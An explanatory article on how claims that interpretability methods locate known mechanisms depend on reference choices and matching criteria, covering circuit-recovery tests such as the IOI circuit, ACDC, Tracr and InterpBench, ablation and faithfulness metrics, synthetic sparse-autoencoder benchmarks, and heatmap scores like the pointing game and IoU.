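# How Matching Criteria Shape Claims That Interpretability Methods Locate Known Mechanisms

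## What it means to say that a method has located a mechanism

Interpretability researchers try to understand what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that looks inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behavior.

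Many interpretability results are claims about location, such as the claim that a few of a model's parts produce some behavior, or that one patch of a photograph led an image classifier to its answer. To test a method for making such claims, researchers often run it on a case where they think they already know the right locations, and count how many it finds. To do this, they need a rule for deciding when a reported location matches a known one. The rule is trivial for some kinds of location, but for others it includes a number that someone has to choose, and a method can look good at one number and poor at another.

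### The places a method can point to

Most models in this literature are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer language model receives text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. It has a stack of layers, each with several attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's, while the MLP transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running list of numbers at each position. Because everything adds to the same stream, a researcher can remove or swap one contribution, run the rest of the model as usual, and see how the output changes.

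Heads and MLPs are the model's components, and activations are the numbers they compute for a particular input. Activations differ from sentence to sentence, while the model's weights stay fixed after training.

An activation h of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. A feature direction φ is a direction in that space said to represent one property, such as the text being in French. The projection φ·h roughly measures how strongly the property is present. The direction need not align with any single neuron. Researchers derive feature directions from labeled examples or with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

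A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behavior. To define one, researchers treat the whole model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) represents GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, as a graph with about 32,000 edges. A circuit might keep a few dozen of these edges or a thousand.

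An attribution heatmap scores each pixel or token in the input, rather than parts of the model's interior, for its influence on the output. A common method is to compute the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. Barez and colleagues point out that such a heatmap can show that a region of the image matters without showing how the model uses it.

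### What a localization claim asserts

A localization claim is a claim that a method has found where in a model or input a known mechanism or feature lies. It is narrower than an explanation. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) defines localization as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behavior, leaving aside what those parts compute. The parts can be as small as a neuron or as large as a range of layers. The behavior must be specified with a dataset, because a part that matters for one set of inputs may do something quite different on another.

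They also made the claim testable. The researcher hypothesizes which paths through the network are important and treats all the others as unimportant. The researcher then feeds the unimportant paths values from a different input and compares the output with the original. If the hypothesis is exactly right, the output doesn't change. In practice it nearly always does, so a hypothesis is judged by how much of the effect under study it explains. Their first hypothesis about how a small two-layer model continues a repeated phrase explained 28.2% of the effect, and a version with more paths explained 48.6%.

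That experiment tests a claim about a model. A claim that a method recovers known mechanisms is less direct, because it treats an earlier claim about a model as the correct answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no consensus on how to evaluate localization claims, and the variety of tests since then suggests that little has changed.

### The usual answer key: indirect object identification

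Circuit researchers most often check their methods against the results of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. It can be solved by listing the names so far, removing any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject 99.3% of the time.

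Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56. Working backward from the output, they replaced each attention head's signal with the signal from a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how much the logit difference changed. The resulting circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which are arranged in 12 layers of 12.

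The main path through the circuit follows the simple procedure closely. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name mover heads copy whatever name they attend to, now mostly "Mary", into the output. Induction heads, with the help of previous token heads, detect the repeated name by another route. The circuit also includes two stranger classes of heads. Negative name mover heads make the correct answer less likely, and backup name mover heads do little until a researcher disables the ordinary name movers, when they begin copying the name instead.

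To check the result, the team replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. Every head in the circuit had an effect in at least one test, though for some heads it was as little as 1% of the original logit difference. In a harder test, the team removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random. When a search picked sets of heads to make them differ, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference, so the 26 heads do not account for everything the model does on this task. The team also left the MLPs largely unexamined.

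The IOI circuit has nonetheless become a standard. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the circuit literature. *S^3martCirc* (2026) presents a new discovery method and counts how much of the IOI circuit the method recovers, calling that circuit the ground truth. How far the circuit deserves that name is disputed, but a recovery test needs some list of components to compare results against.

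### The steps of a recovery test

Whatever kind of location is at stake, a recovery test goes through the same steps, though papers do not always spell them all out.

1. Choose a reference, the set of locations to take as correct. For IOI this could be the list of 26 heads.
2. Run the method and collect its marks. A mark is one location that the method reports, with a score for its confidence or importance.
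3. Set a score threshold and discard every mark that falls below it. Keeping the top 15 marks comes to the same thing.
4. Apply a matching criterion, the rule that decides whether a mark counts as having found a reference location. If the rule contains a number, such as a distance, an overlap or a cosine similarity, that number is the matching threshold.
5. Apply an assignment rule, which pairs marks with reference locations and says whether one of them may count twice.
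6. Count the marks that match, the marks that match nothing, and the reference locations that no mark has found.
7. Turn the counts into a summary number.

With attention heads, steps 4 and 5 are easy to overlook because a head is either on the list or not, but there is still a choice of unit. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as heads at particular token positions, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) keeps that unit, with a separate switch for each head at each position. Other studies ignore position and count whole heads, so they would accept the right head at the wrong position, which counts as a miss when positions must match.

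The score threshold and the matching threshold are separate settings, and confusing them is easy because both make a test stricter or more lenient. Take an invented example. An annotator has marked the center of the one bird in a photograph, and a heatmap has three peaks:

| Peak | Score | Distance from the bird's center |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 12 pixels |
| B | 0.7 | 3 pixels |
| C | 0.4 | 40 pixels |

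With a score threshold of 0.5, the method reports marks A and B. If a mark must lie within 5 pixels of the bird, B is a hit and A is a false mark. If the limit is 15 pixels, both are close enough, and the assignment rule determines whether one bird can count as two hits. Raising the score threshold to 0.8 removes B but leaves the heatmap unchanged, so the method now misses the bird under the 5-pixel limit and finds it under the 15-pixel limit.

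### From counts to scores

A true positive is a mark that matches a reference location, and a false positive is a mark that matches none. A false negative is a reference location that no mark matches. When the candidates form a fixed list, as attention heads do, there are also true negatives, which are candidates neither marked nor in the reference.

In one experiment, *CircuitKIT* ran edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping each connection, on GPT-2 small and the IOI task. It compared the method's 15 top-scoring components with a reference of 15 heads, a shorter list than the original 26. The published scores imply that nine of the 15 components were reference heads, so the other six were false positives and the method missed six reference heads. GPT-2 small has 156 candidates (144 heads and 12 MLPs), which leaves 135 true negatives.

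| Score | Formula | This count |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | true positives / all marks | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| Recall (true-positive rate) | true positives / all reference locations | 9/15 = 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | false positives / all candidates outside the reference | 6/141 = 0.04 |
| Jaccard overlap | true positives / everything in either list | 9/21 = 0.43 |

Precision and recall are equal here only because the two lists have the same length; they can differ widely. Conmy and colleagues show one run of their own method, ACDC, that returned nine heads, all of them among the original 26. Its precision is 1.0, but its recall is 9/26, or 0.35. ACDC removes connections one at a time as long as the output barely changes, and a stricter or looser limit on that change would have produced a different number of heads.

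The false-positive rate in the table is only 4%, even though two in five marks were wrong, because the denominator includes the 135 components that nobody proposed. Circuits are small relative to models, so false-positive rates in this field tend to look low even when many of the marks are wrong.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate across all score thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the threshold admits no candidates, to the top right, where it admits all of them. The count above gives one point on such a curve, with a false-positive rate of 0.04 and a true-positive rate of 0.60. The area under the curve measures how well the scores rank reference items above other items. It is 1 when every reference item outscores every other item, and random scores give 0.5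 on average. Conmy and colleagues drew these curves for edges, counting an edge as positive if it belonged to the published circuit. ACDC reached an area of 0.869 on IOI in their main setting. *IBCircuit* (2026) uses the same scheme for nodes.

An ordinary ROC curve varies only the score threshold. The matching criterion has already sorted the candidates into positives and negatives before the curve is drawn. This does little harm for whole heads, since there is no matching threshold to vary. But in the bird example, tolerances of 5 and 15 pixels would give two different curves, and a reader who sees only one cannot work out the other. Heatmap peaks can also fall anywhere, so there is no natural list of true negatives to count. Radiologists developed the free-response and localization versions of the ROC curve for this problem.

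### Recovery and faithfulness

Recovery is whether a method found the listed parts, and faithfulness is how well the parts it found reproduce the model's behavior when everything else is removed or replaced. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes faithfulness as the usual measure in circuit benchmarks. In the *CircuitKIT* experiment, a method called CD-T scored 0.89 and 1.00 on two faithfulness tests but found none of the 15 reference heads, mostly because it pointed to MLPs, which that reference leaves out. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found altered circuits that scored higher on faithfulness than a known mechanism of the same size but reproduced less of the model's behavior on new prompts.

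## What the predicted locations are compared with

Recovery tests use several kinds of reference. Circuit researchers either take a circuit that people found by hand in a trained model or build a model with a known circuit. Tests of learned features often use synthetic activations with planted directions, and tests of heatmaps often use regions people drew on images. In each case, researchers know some things for certain and assume others, and the assumptions affect what a good score means.

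### Circuits found by hand

For a circuit found by hand, such as the one for indirect object identification (IOI), researchers know for certain only how much the output changed when they replaced particular activations on particular prompts. They infer from these results that the model uses the listed components, and no others, for the task.

Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC against several published circuits. They warned that these circuits probably include superfluous edges and omit more important ones, since people built them and often reported gaps in their own understanding.

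Wang and colleagues had drawn the IOI circuit as groups of heads with arrows between the groups. To turn this into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next wherever there was an arrow, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. The reference could therefore include edges that no experiment had tested individually.

Another of their references was a circuit that a small four-layer model uses to complete docstrings, the comments that describe a Python function. The researchers who found it had only speculated about which edges mattered, because they had no software for testing single edges. Conmy and colleagues kept the resulting circuit as a reference even though, when they ran it on its own, it gave the right variable name a raw score 1.6 lower than the wrong ones on average. The full model scored the right name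 0.48 higher than the wrong ones.

Geng and colleagues later made edge lists from the same publications and arrived at different sizes. (In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.)

| Published circuit | Edges in Conmy and colleagues | Edges in Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 963 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 235 |
| Docstring | 37 | 24 |

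Software packages count edges differently, which may explain some of the difference, but some also comes from judgments about what to include. For Greater-Than, Conmy and colleagues left out many connections in the original description because those alone would have made up more than half of the circuit.

Some papers nonetheless rely heavily on these references. *MechRL* (2026), which trains reinforcement-learning agents to search for circuits, argues that an agent that recovers a published circuit has captured the real mechanism, because people found that circuit without using the agent's reward. This argument has some force, since two independent procedures are unlikely to make the same mistake by accident. But the procedures are not fully independent if both judge components by patching or ablating them, because they could then share any errors those interventions produce.

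### Programs compiled into transformers

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork by building the model themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a working transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that treats each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that moves information between positions becomes an attention head. The compiler builds a block for each operation, arranges the blocks in layers so that each runs after the ones it depends on, and gives each variable its own dimensions of the residual stream.

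One of their example programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP writes a 1 wherever the token is "x" and a 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages these numbers over the positions so far, and the remaining layers do nothing.

In a compiled model, both the program and the location of each step are known with certainty. Testing a method on such a model assumes that success there is some evidence about how the method performs on trained models. But compiled models are unusual. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, which occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the feature directions overlap. Lindner and colleagues advised treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

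They also tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream. The fraction program performed just as well after a reduction from 14 dimensions to 6. A compressed sorting program stayed almost perfectly accurate too, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It stored each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible position, so the compiler's labels were no longer an exact reference for the compressed model.

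### When the correct circuit depends on the ablation

Even an exact program does not determine which edges belong in the circuit. Researchers test whether an edge is needed by ablating it, which means replacing the signal it carries and checking whether the output gets worse. The replacement can be zeros (zero ablation), the signal's average over many inputs (mean ablation), or the signal from one other input (resampling). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that this choice can change which edges belong in the correct circuit.

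In the fraction program, which circuit researchers call X-Proportion, the attention head that does the averaging receives one edge from the MLP and another directly from the input. The model uses the input edge only for positional information, which is where each token stands in the sequence. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces the signal with one from another input, which carries the same positional information because the third token is third in every input. The output therefore does not change, and the edge is not needed in the circuit.

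Conmy and colleagues used the edges needed under zero ablation as their reference, but their main experiments searched for circuits by resampling. None of the three methods they tested recovered the circuit fully. ACDC already worked on edges, and Miller and colleagues adapted the other two to do the same. All three recovered the circuit perfectly when scored against the edges needed under resampling. At least in this case, the apparent failure of the methods came from a mismatch between the methods and the reference.

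Conmy and colleagues had encountered the same problem in their Tracr experiments. They scrambled the positional information in the replacement inputs because otherwise they recovered none of the components that depend only on position. With zero ablation, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly.

A list of edges is correct only for a given task, set of prompts and kind of ablation, so neither of these two is simply the correct one. Miller and colleagues say that one has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task. The same question comes up for IOI. Zero ablation would also test the machinery that makes GPT-2 small predict a name, whereas mean ablation leaves that machinery's constant signal in place and tests only the choice between names. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had tested their circuits in the same way, so a new method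 can easily be compared with a reference that addresses a slightly different question.

### Models trained to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to provide models that fall between compiled and ordinary ones. They trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits chosen in advance, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

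The training builds on interchange intervention training, in which researchers assign each step of the chosen circuit to a part of the new model. During training, they run the model on one input but give one part the activation it would have had on a second input. They make the same swap in the chosen circuit and penalize the model if the two outputs differ. This procedure never swaps activations in parts with no assigned step, so those parts can learn to help compute the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that they did. Their stricter version also swaps activations in the unassigned parts and penalizes any change in the output. They trained the 16 main models until every swap of both kinds gave the required output on held-out data.

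We know that swapping an assigned part of these models has the intended effect and that swapping any other part leaves the answer alone, at least on the kinds of inputs used in training. Concluding that the chosen circuit is the model's actual mechanism requires an assumption. When Gupta and colleagues used zero ablation instead, parts outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledged that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but added that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable. The explanation from X-Proportion may partly account for the effect they saw. Training allows an unassigned part to contribute something constant, which swapping preserves and zeroing removes.

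Each model also performs only one small algorithm, whereas a language model does many things at once. Gradients inside the models are very small, possibly because the models were required to score perfectly, and this may explain why some gradient-based methods did worse than ACDC on the benchmark. If so, those methods scored lower because of an unusual property of the benchmark's models. In the IOI model, each step corresponds to a whole layer of four heads, so the reference doesn't specify which head a method should find.

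The result also depends on whether circuits are compared by components or by edges. InterpBench specifies its circuits as components. Geng and colleagues needed edges, and they found that copying only the edges drawn between those components could leave out signals that the original circuit used. They instead kept every outgoing connection of every listed component, and the outputs then matched almost exactly. For one task, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. A method that returned exactly the 30 drawn edges would have a recall of about 5% against the longer list.

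### Planted directions and drawn regions

For feature directions, researchers can generate artificial activations instead of taking them from a model. In a simple version, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, then makes each activation by adding together about 20 of them with random strengths. The researchers therefore know every direction and which ones are active in each sample. The test's value depends on the superposition hypothesis, which assumes that real activations are also sums of a few directions from a large set.

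*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) makes the artificial data more realistic by including some features that tend to occur together and others that form hierarchies. Sparse autoencoders trained on this data show several problems already known from real language models, which is some evidence that the resemblance is useful.

Even when everything about the data is known, the reference still depends on which features the autoencoder is expected to find. The standard version of that benchmark has 16,384 features, but the recommended autoencoder can learn only 4,096 directions. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) assumes that it learns roughly the first 4,096, and represents an ideal result with a "perfect oracle", an artificial autoencoder that has exactly those directions.

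Heatmap studies often use outlines that people have drawn around the object in a photograph. An outline shows where the object is, to within the annotator's precision, but not whether the classifier used that region. A model might recognize boats partly by the water around them, and a heatmap that correctly highlighted the water would then score badly. Some experimenters address this by manipulating the training data, for example by tying the label to the image's background, so that they know more about what the classifier has to use. Lindner and colleagues, who discuss this work, note that it gives a known answer for only part of the model.

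### Whether faithfulness makes a reference unnecessary

Because of these difficulties, one might evaluate a circuit by its faithfulness instead of comparing it with a reference. If a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the model's behavior when everything else is ablated, it may not matter whether it agrees with a reference list. Faithfulness can also be measured on models that nobody has studied before.

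But faithfulness scores also depend on how the ablation is done. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads and got a score of 87% for the IOI circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, keeping the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%. In *CircuitKIT*, a circuit found for the same task by a variant of edge attribution patching scored 1.000 on a patching test but 0.217 when the researchers zeroed everything outside it. More than one circuit can also have a high score. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that intervention but does not yet show that the behavior has a unique location.

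Geng and colleagues asked whether faithfulness at least picks the better of two circuits. They used fourteen tasks, ten from InterpBench and four in ordinary language models. For each task they took the reference circuit and made altered versions of the same size by exchanging some of its components for others, from a single component up to 75% of them. They then scored every circuit in two ways:

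- Faithfulness was how closely the circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts, under resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
- Held-out behavior was usually how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always under resampling. For Greater-Than it was how often the circuit gave a valid later year.

A pair of circuits is misranked when the one with worse held-out behavior has the higher faithfulness. Among pairs of altered circuits, resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% on the language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on InterpBench. Zero ablation was often much worse. On Greater-Than, it misranked 53.4% of pairs, and the circuit it ranked higher was on average 25.5 percentage points worse. On one InterpBench task, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons with the known mechanism, and that circuit was worse by 61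 points on average.

The problem also appeared among circuits that automatic methods found. On the four language-model tasks, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Some disagreement is expected, especially between circuits that are almost equally good, because matching probabilities and matching answers are different goals. Under resampling, many of the pairs were close. Among the automatically found circuits, the average loss from a misranking was below 2 points for every method. Among the altered language-model circuits, the loss was 5 points or more in 333 of the 2,879 misrankings. Misranking is therefore a serious problem for zero ablation and a milder one for resampling, where faithfulness usually separates good circuits from bad ones but is less reliable for choosing among good ones.

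Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to "context distortion". Ablating everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components that remain, so the test may favor circuits that work well with altered inputs. To check this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that reversed the ranking when restored, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough.

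This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to the errors, although the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair. The researchers acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information that the circuit could not have computed. Their measure of held-out behavior also does not identify the true mechanism, since a circuit can produce the right answers through a different one. The study shows that faithfulness can be a poor guide to behavior, so it probably cannot replace a reference for the mechanism behind that behavior.

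### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Both kinds of test depend on what economists call identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to support a causal claim. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not work through a normally inactive parallel pathway. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability researchers rarely state these assumptions and often report a metric such as faithfulness instead.

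The first audit covered ten well-known papers, including those on IOI and ACDC. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five used a validation metric as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind it, and three did so to some degree. The papers were hand-picked, and only one person coded them. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again found no such section, but they worked from abstracts and basic details, which are unlikely to contain one. Of the 30 papers, 19 or 26 used a metric in place of stated assumptions, depending on how coding disagreements were resolved. The counts are therefore only a rough indication of how common the problem is.

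The argument does not depend on the counts. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if one failed. A paper that used the IOI circuit as its reference would have to state, for example, that it assumes the 26 heads cover every important pathway. Readers could compare that assumption with the result of Wang and colleagues' own hardest test, which suggested that the heads miss some important pathways.

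### Wrong references and loose criteria

An error in the reference and a loose matching criterion can both make a recovery score misleading, but they do so in different ways.

Suppose a model uses 20 components for some task. The published reference also lists 20, but it includes four that the model doesn't use and omits four that it does. A method that finds the true mechanism exactly will have a precision and recall of 0.8, because the wrong entries lower its recall and the missing ones lower its precision. A method that makes the same mistakes as the reference, perhaps because it relies on the same kind of ablation, will score 1.0 on both. A faulty reference can therefore raise or lower scores, and it can reverse the ranking of two methods.

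If the predicted locations and the reference stay the same, loosening the matching criterion can turn misses into hits but not the reverse, so each method's score either rises or stays the same. The gain is often largest for methods that predict many scattered locations, since some of these will fall near a reference location by chance.

Researchers can detect a loose matching criterion by tightening it or by checking how well randomly chosen locations would score. Neither check will show that the reference is wrong, which requires other evidence about the mechanism, such as a second reference built with a different ablation.

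The two problems can also partly cancel each other out. If an annotator clicked 8 pixels from the center of a bird, a heatmap that peaked at the true center would fail a 5-pixel limit but pass a 15-pixel one. The looser limit would be fairer in that case, so the right limit depends partly on how precise the reference is.

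## How attribution heatmaps are matched to marked regions

An attribution heatmap gives every pixel a number, while a box or outline around an object only separates the pixels inside from those outside, so comparing the two requires simplifying the heatmap. Four ways of doing this are common, and the same heatmap can score well under one and badly under another. None of them divides the heatmap into separate marks that could each be judged right or wrong.

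Let Aᵢ be the attribution of pixel i, with negative values set to zero. Let Gᵢ be 1 if pixel i is inside the marked region and 0 otherwise.

### The pointing game

Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest point of the heatmap.

1. Find the pixel with the highest attribution for the object's class.
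2. Count a hit if this pixel lies inside the marked region, or within a set tolerance of it. Otherwise count a miss.
3. For each class, compute hits / (hits + misses), then average over the classes.

The tolerance was set at 15 pixels because one method in the comparison, class activation mapping (CAM), produced maps only 7 cells across on the shorter side, for images 224 pixels across. Each cell covered about 32 pixels across, so CAM could not place its peak more precisely than that. TorchRay, a widely used software library, also uses 15 pixels as its default. The margin hardly matters for a large object, but for a square 20 pixels wide it increases the area that counts as a hit to nearly six times the area of the square.

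Photographers tend to center their subjects, which also makes the pointing game easier. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, always pointing at the center of the image scored 69.5%, while layer-wise relevance propagation, an established heatmap method, scored 68.1% on one of the networks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reported results on a harder subset, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present. On that subset, pointing at the center scored 42.6%, and their best method scored 72.3%.

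Some heatmaps have no single highest point. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) searched for the region of a given size that best preserved the classifier's output, and every pixel in that region counted equally. For the pointing game, they computed regions of four sizes, added them together and blurred the sum. Their score of 88.0% on the same photographs, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM, therefore depends partly on the sizes and the amount of blur they chose.

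### Intersection over union

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The researcher first binarizes the heatmap, which means keeping the pixels above some threshold as the highlighted region H and discarding the rest. With G as the marked region,

IoU = (pixels in both H and G) / (pixels in H or G or both).

This is the Jaccard overlap from the circuit example, applied to pixels. The threshold is a score threshold, and researchers have set it in several ways:

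- **A fraction of the heatmap's maximum.** Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, found fractions of 0.2 and 0.15 in earlier papers.
- **A multiple of the heatmap's average.** Zhang and colleagues tried multiples from 0 to 10 and chose one for each method on held-out images.
- **A fixed share of the map.** *READ* (2026), which presents a heatmap method for video, uses the top 25%.
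- **The size of the reference.** *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of faults in electrical signals, highlights exactly as many points as the reference contains.
- **Whichever threshold scores best.** Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, select it on held-out images. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tried 19 values and kept the best one for each method.

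These rules can give the same heatmap very different scores. If the highlighted region always fills a quarter of the frame, even a perfect heatmap can't score above 0.2 for an object that fills 5% of it. Making the highlighted region the same size as the reference removes that limit, but it gives every method the correct size instead of testing whether the method can find it. It also makes high scores trivial when the target is nearly the whole signal, a problem noted in the electrical study.

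### Weakly supervised localization

In weakly supervised localization, researchers try to locate objects using a classifier whose training labels name the object but do not show where it is. They binarize the heatmap, draw the tightest box around the highlighted region, and compare this box with one drawn by a person. The usual rule counts the image as correct if the IoU of the two boxes is at least 0.5. Choe and colleagues write the resulting score as

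BoxAcc(τ, δ) = share of images in which IoU(predicted box, marked box) ≥ δ.

Here τ is the binarization threshold and δ is the matching threshold. The convention of 0.5 sets δ but not τ. Researchers must also choose how to draw the box when the highlighted region is in several pieces. The standard rule is to draw it around the largest piece and ignore the others.

Zhang and colleagues' results show that the choice of criterion can change which version of a method scores better. They proposed a plain version of their method and a contrastive one that subtracts evidence that also counts against the class. With the same type of network, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game and the plain version 79.3%. But when they drew boxes on ImageNet photographs, the contrastive version was wrong on 57.0% of images and the plain version on only 38.7%. The contrastive version tends to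 highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which helps it point to the object but makes its boxes too small.

### The energy-based pointing game

The fourth criterion measures what share of the positive attribution falls inside the marked region:

Energy = Σ AᵢGᵢ / Σ Aᵢ.

*Score-CAM* (2019) introduced this score and a new heatmap method. The score doesn't require binarizing the heatmap, and Rao and colleagues prefer it to IoU partly because strongly highlighted pixels count for more than faint ones. Results still depend on which images researchers include. A uniform heatmap scores the object's share of the image, so large objects produce high scores whatever the method. *Score-CAM* left out images in which the object filled more than half the frame or the class had more than one box.

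On 500 of the remaining images, Score-CAM scored 63.7% and Grad-CAM 48.1%. *IS-CAM* (2020) repeated the comparison with the same type of network on 2,000 randomly selected images. The scores were 43.07% and 42.69%, so Score-CAM's lead fell from 15.6 points to 0.38. Random selection includes the large objects that the first test excluded, which should raise scores, so it probably does not explain the drop. The cause is unclear, but the difference between the two tests shows that a score can depend heavily on the test setup even without an explicit threshold.

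### One heatmap under all four criteria

Suppose the marked object is a 10-by-10-pixel square. A heatmap highlights 45 pixels, all inside the object, and these hold all of the heatmap's positive attribution.

| Criterion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | the peak is inside the object | hit |
| Energy | all positive attribution is inside | 1.0 |
| IoU | 45/100 | 0.45 |
| IoU of at least 0.3 | 0.45 ≥ 0.3 | pass |
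| IoU of at least 0.5 | 0.45 < 0.5 | fail |

The IoU is 0.45 when the binarization threshold is low enough to keep all 45 pixels. A threshold that kept only the strongest 25 would lower the IoU to 0.25, and the heatmap would also fail the 0.3 cutoff.

The box test also depends on the shape of the region. If the 45 pixels form a block of 9 by 5, the box has an IoU of 0.45 and fails at a threshold of 0.5. If they form a thin cross that reaches all four sides of the object, the box covers the whole square and the IoU is 1.0. If they form two separate blocks of 25 and 20 pixels, the box covers only the larger block and the IoU is 0.25.

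A second heatmap spreads its attribution evenly over the whole object and 60 pixels around it. Its IoU and energy score are both 100/160, or about 0.63. The first heatmap scores higher on energy and the second on IoU. The energy score is better suited to testing whether the classifier's evidence lies within the object, while IoU is better suited to testing whether the heatmap outlines it.

### How binarization thresholds produced apparent progress

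Critics complained that CAM, introduced in 2016, highlighted only the most distinctive part of an object. Later methods tried to cover more of the object, and the published share of images with both the right class and a good enough box rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

Choe and colleagues argued that much of this progress was illusory. Methods that spread attribution more evenly leave more pixels above a fixed threshold, so they produce bigger boxes even if they are no better at separating the object from the background. Earlier papers had also set the threshold inconsistently. Some fixed it, one searched a grid of values, and another did not discuss it.

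One paper retested CAM and five later methods on three datasets and three types of network, giving every method the same number of annotated images for tuning. It scored each method at its best threshold on the two datasets with boxes, and across all thresholds on the third. The largest average gain over CAM was 0.2 percentage points, and three of the five methods did worse than CAM. The reasons it gave for the gap between these results and the published ones included differences among earlier papers in thresholding, in the amount of annotated data used for tuning, and in training settings.

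Using a single IoU threshold of 0.5 might have hidden some real progress. Choe and colleagues later averaged the box results over thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and evaluated each model at the end of training rather than at its best point. All five later methods scored below CAM, by between 0.3 and 2.0 points on average. This makes the conclusion that they did not improve on CAM considerably more convincing than a result at one threshold would.

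Using each method's best threshold makes the comparison fair, but finding that threshold requires the boxes in the test set. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that a real user would have no boxes. When they chose models using only class labels, and thresholds using only the image, localization accuracy declined significantly. The best-threshold score is therefore better for comparing heatmaps than for predicting how useful they would be in practice.

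*Unpacking the Evaluators* (Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia, 2026) extended this kind of analysis to the format of the reference. The researchers turned each marked region into four references: the region itself, its boundary, a box and a point. They then scored four heatmap methods on two sets of synthetic shapes and two sets of medical images, using both continuous and binarized versions of each criterion. On chest CT scans, switching between the two versions changed which reference format ranked first for three of the four methods.

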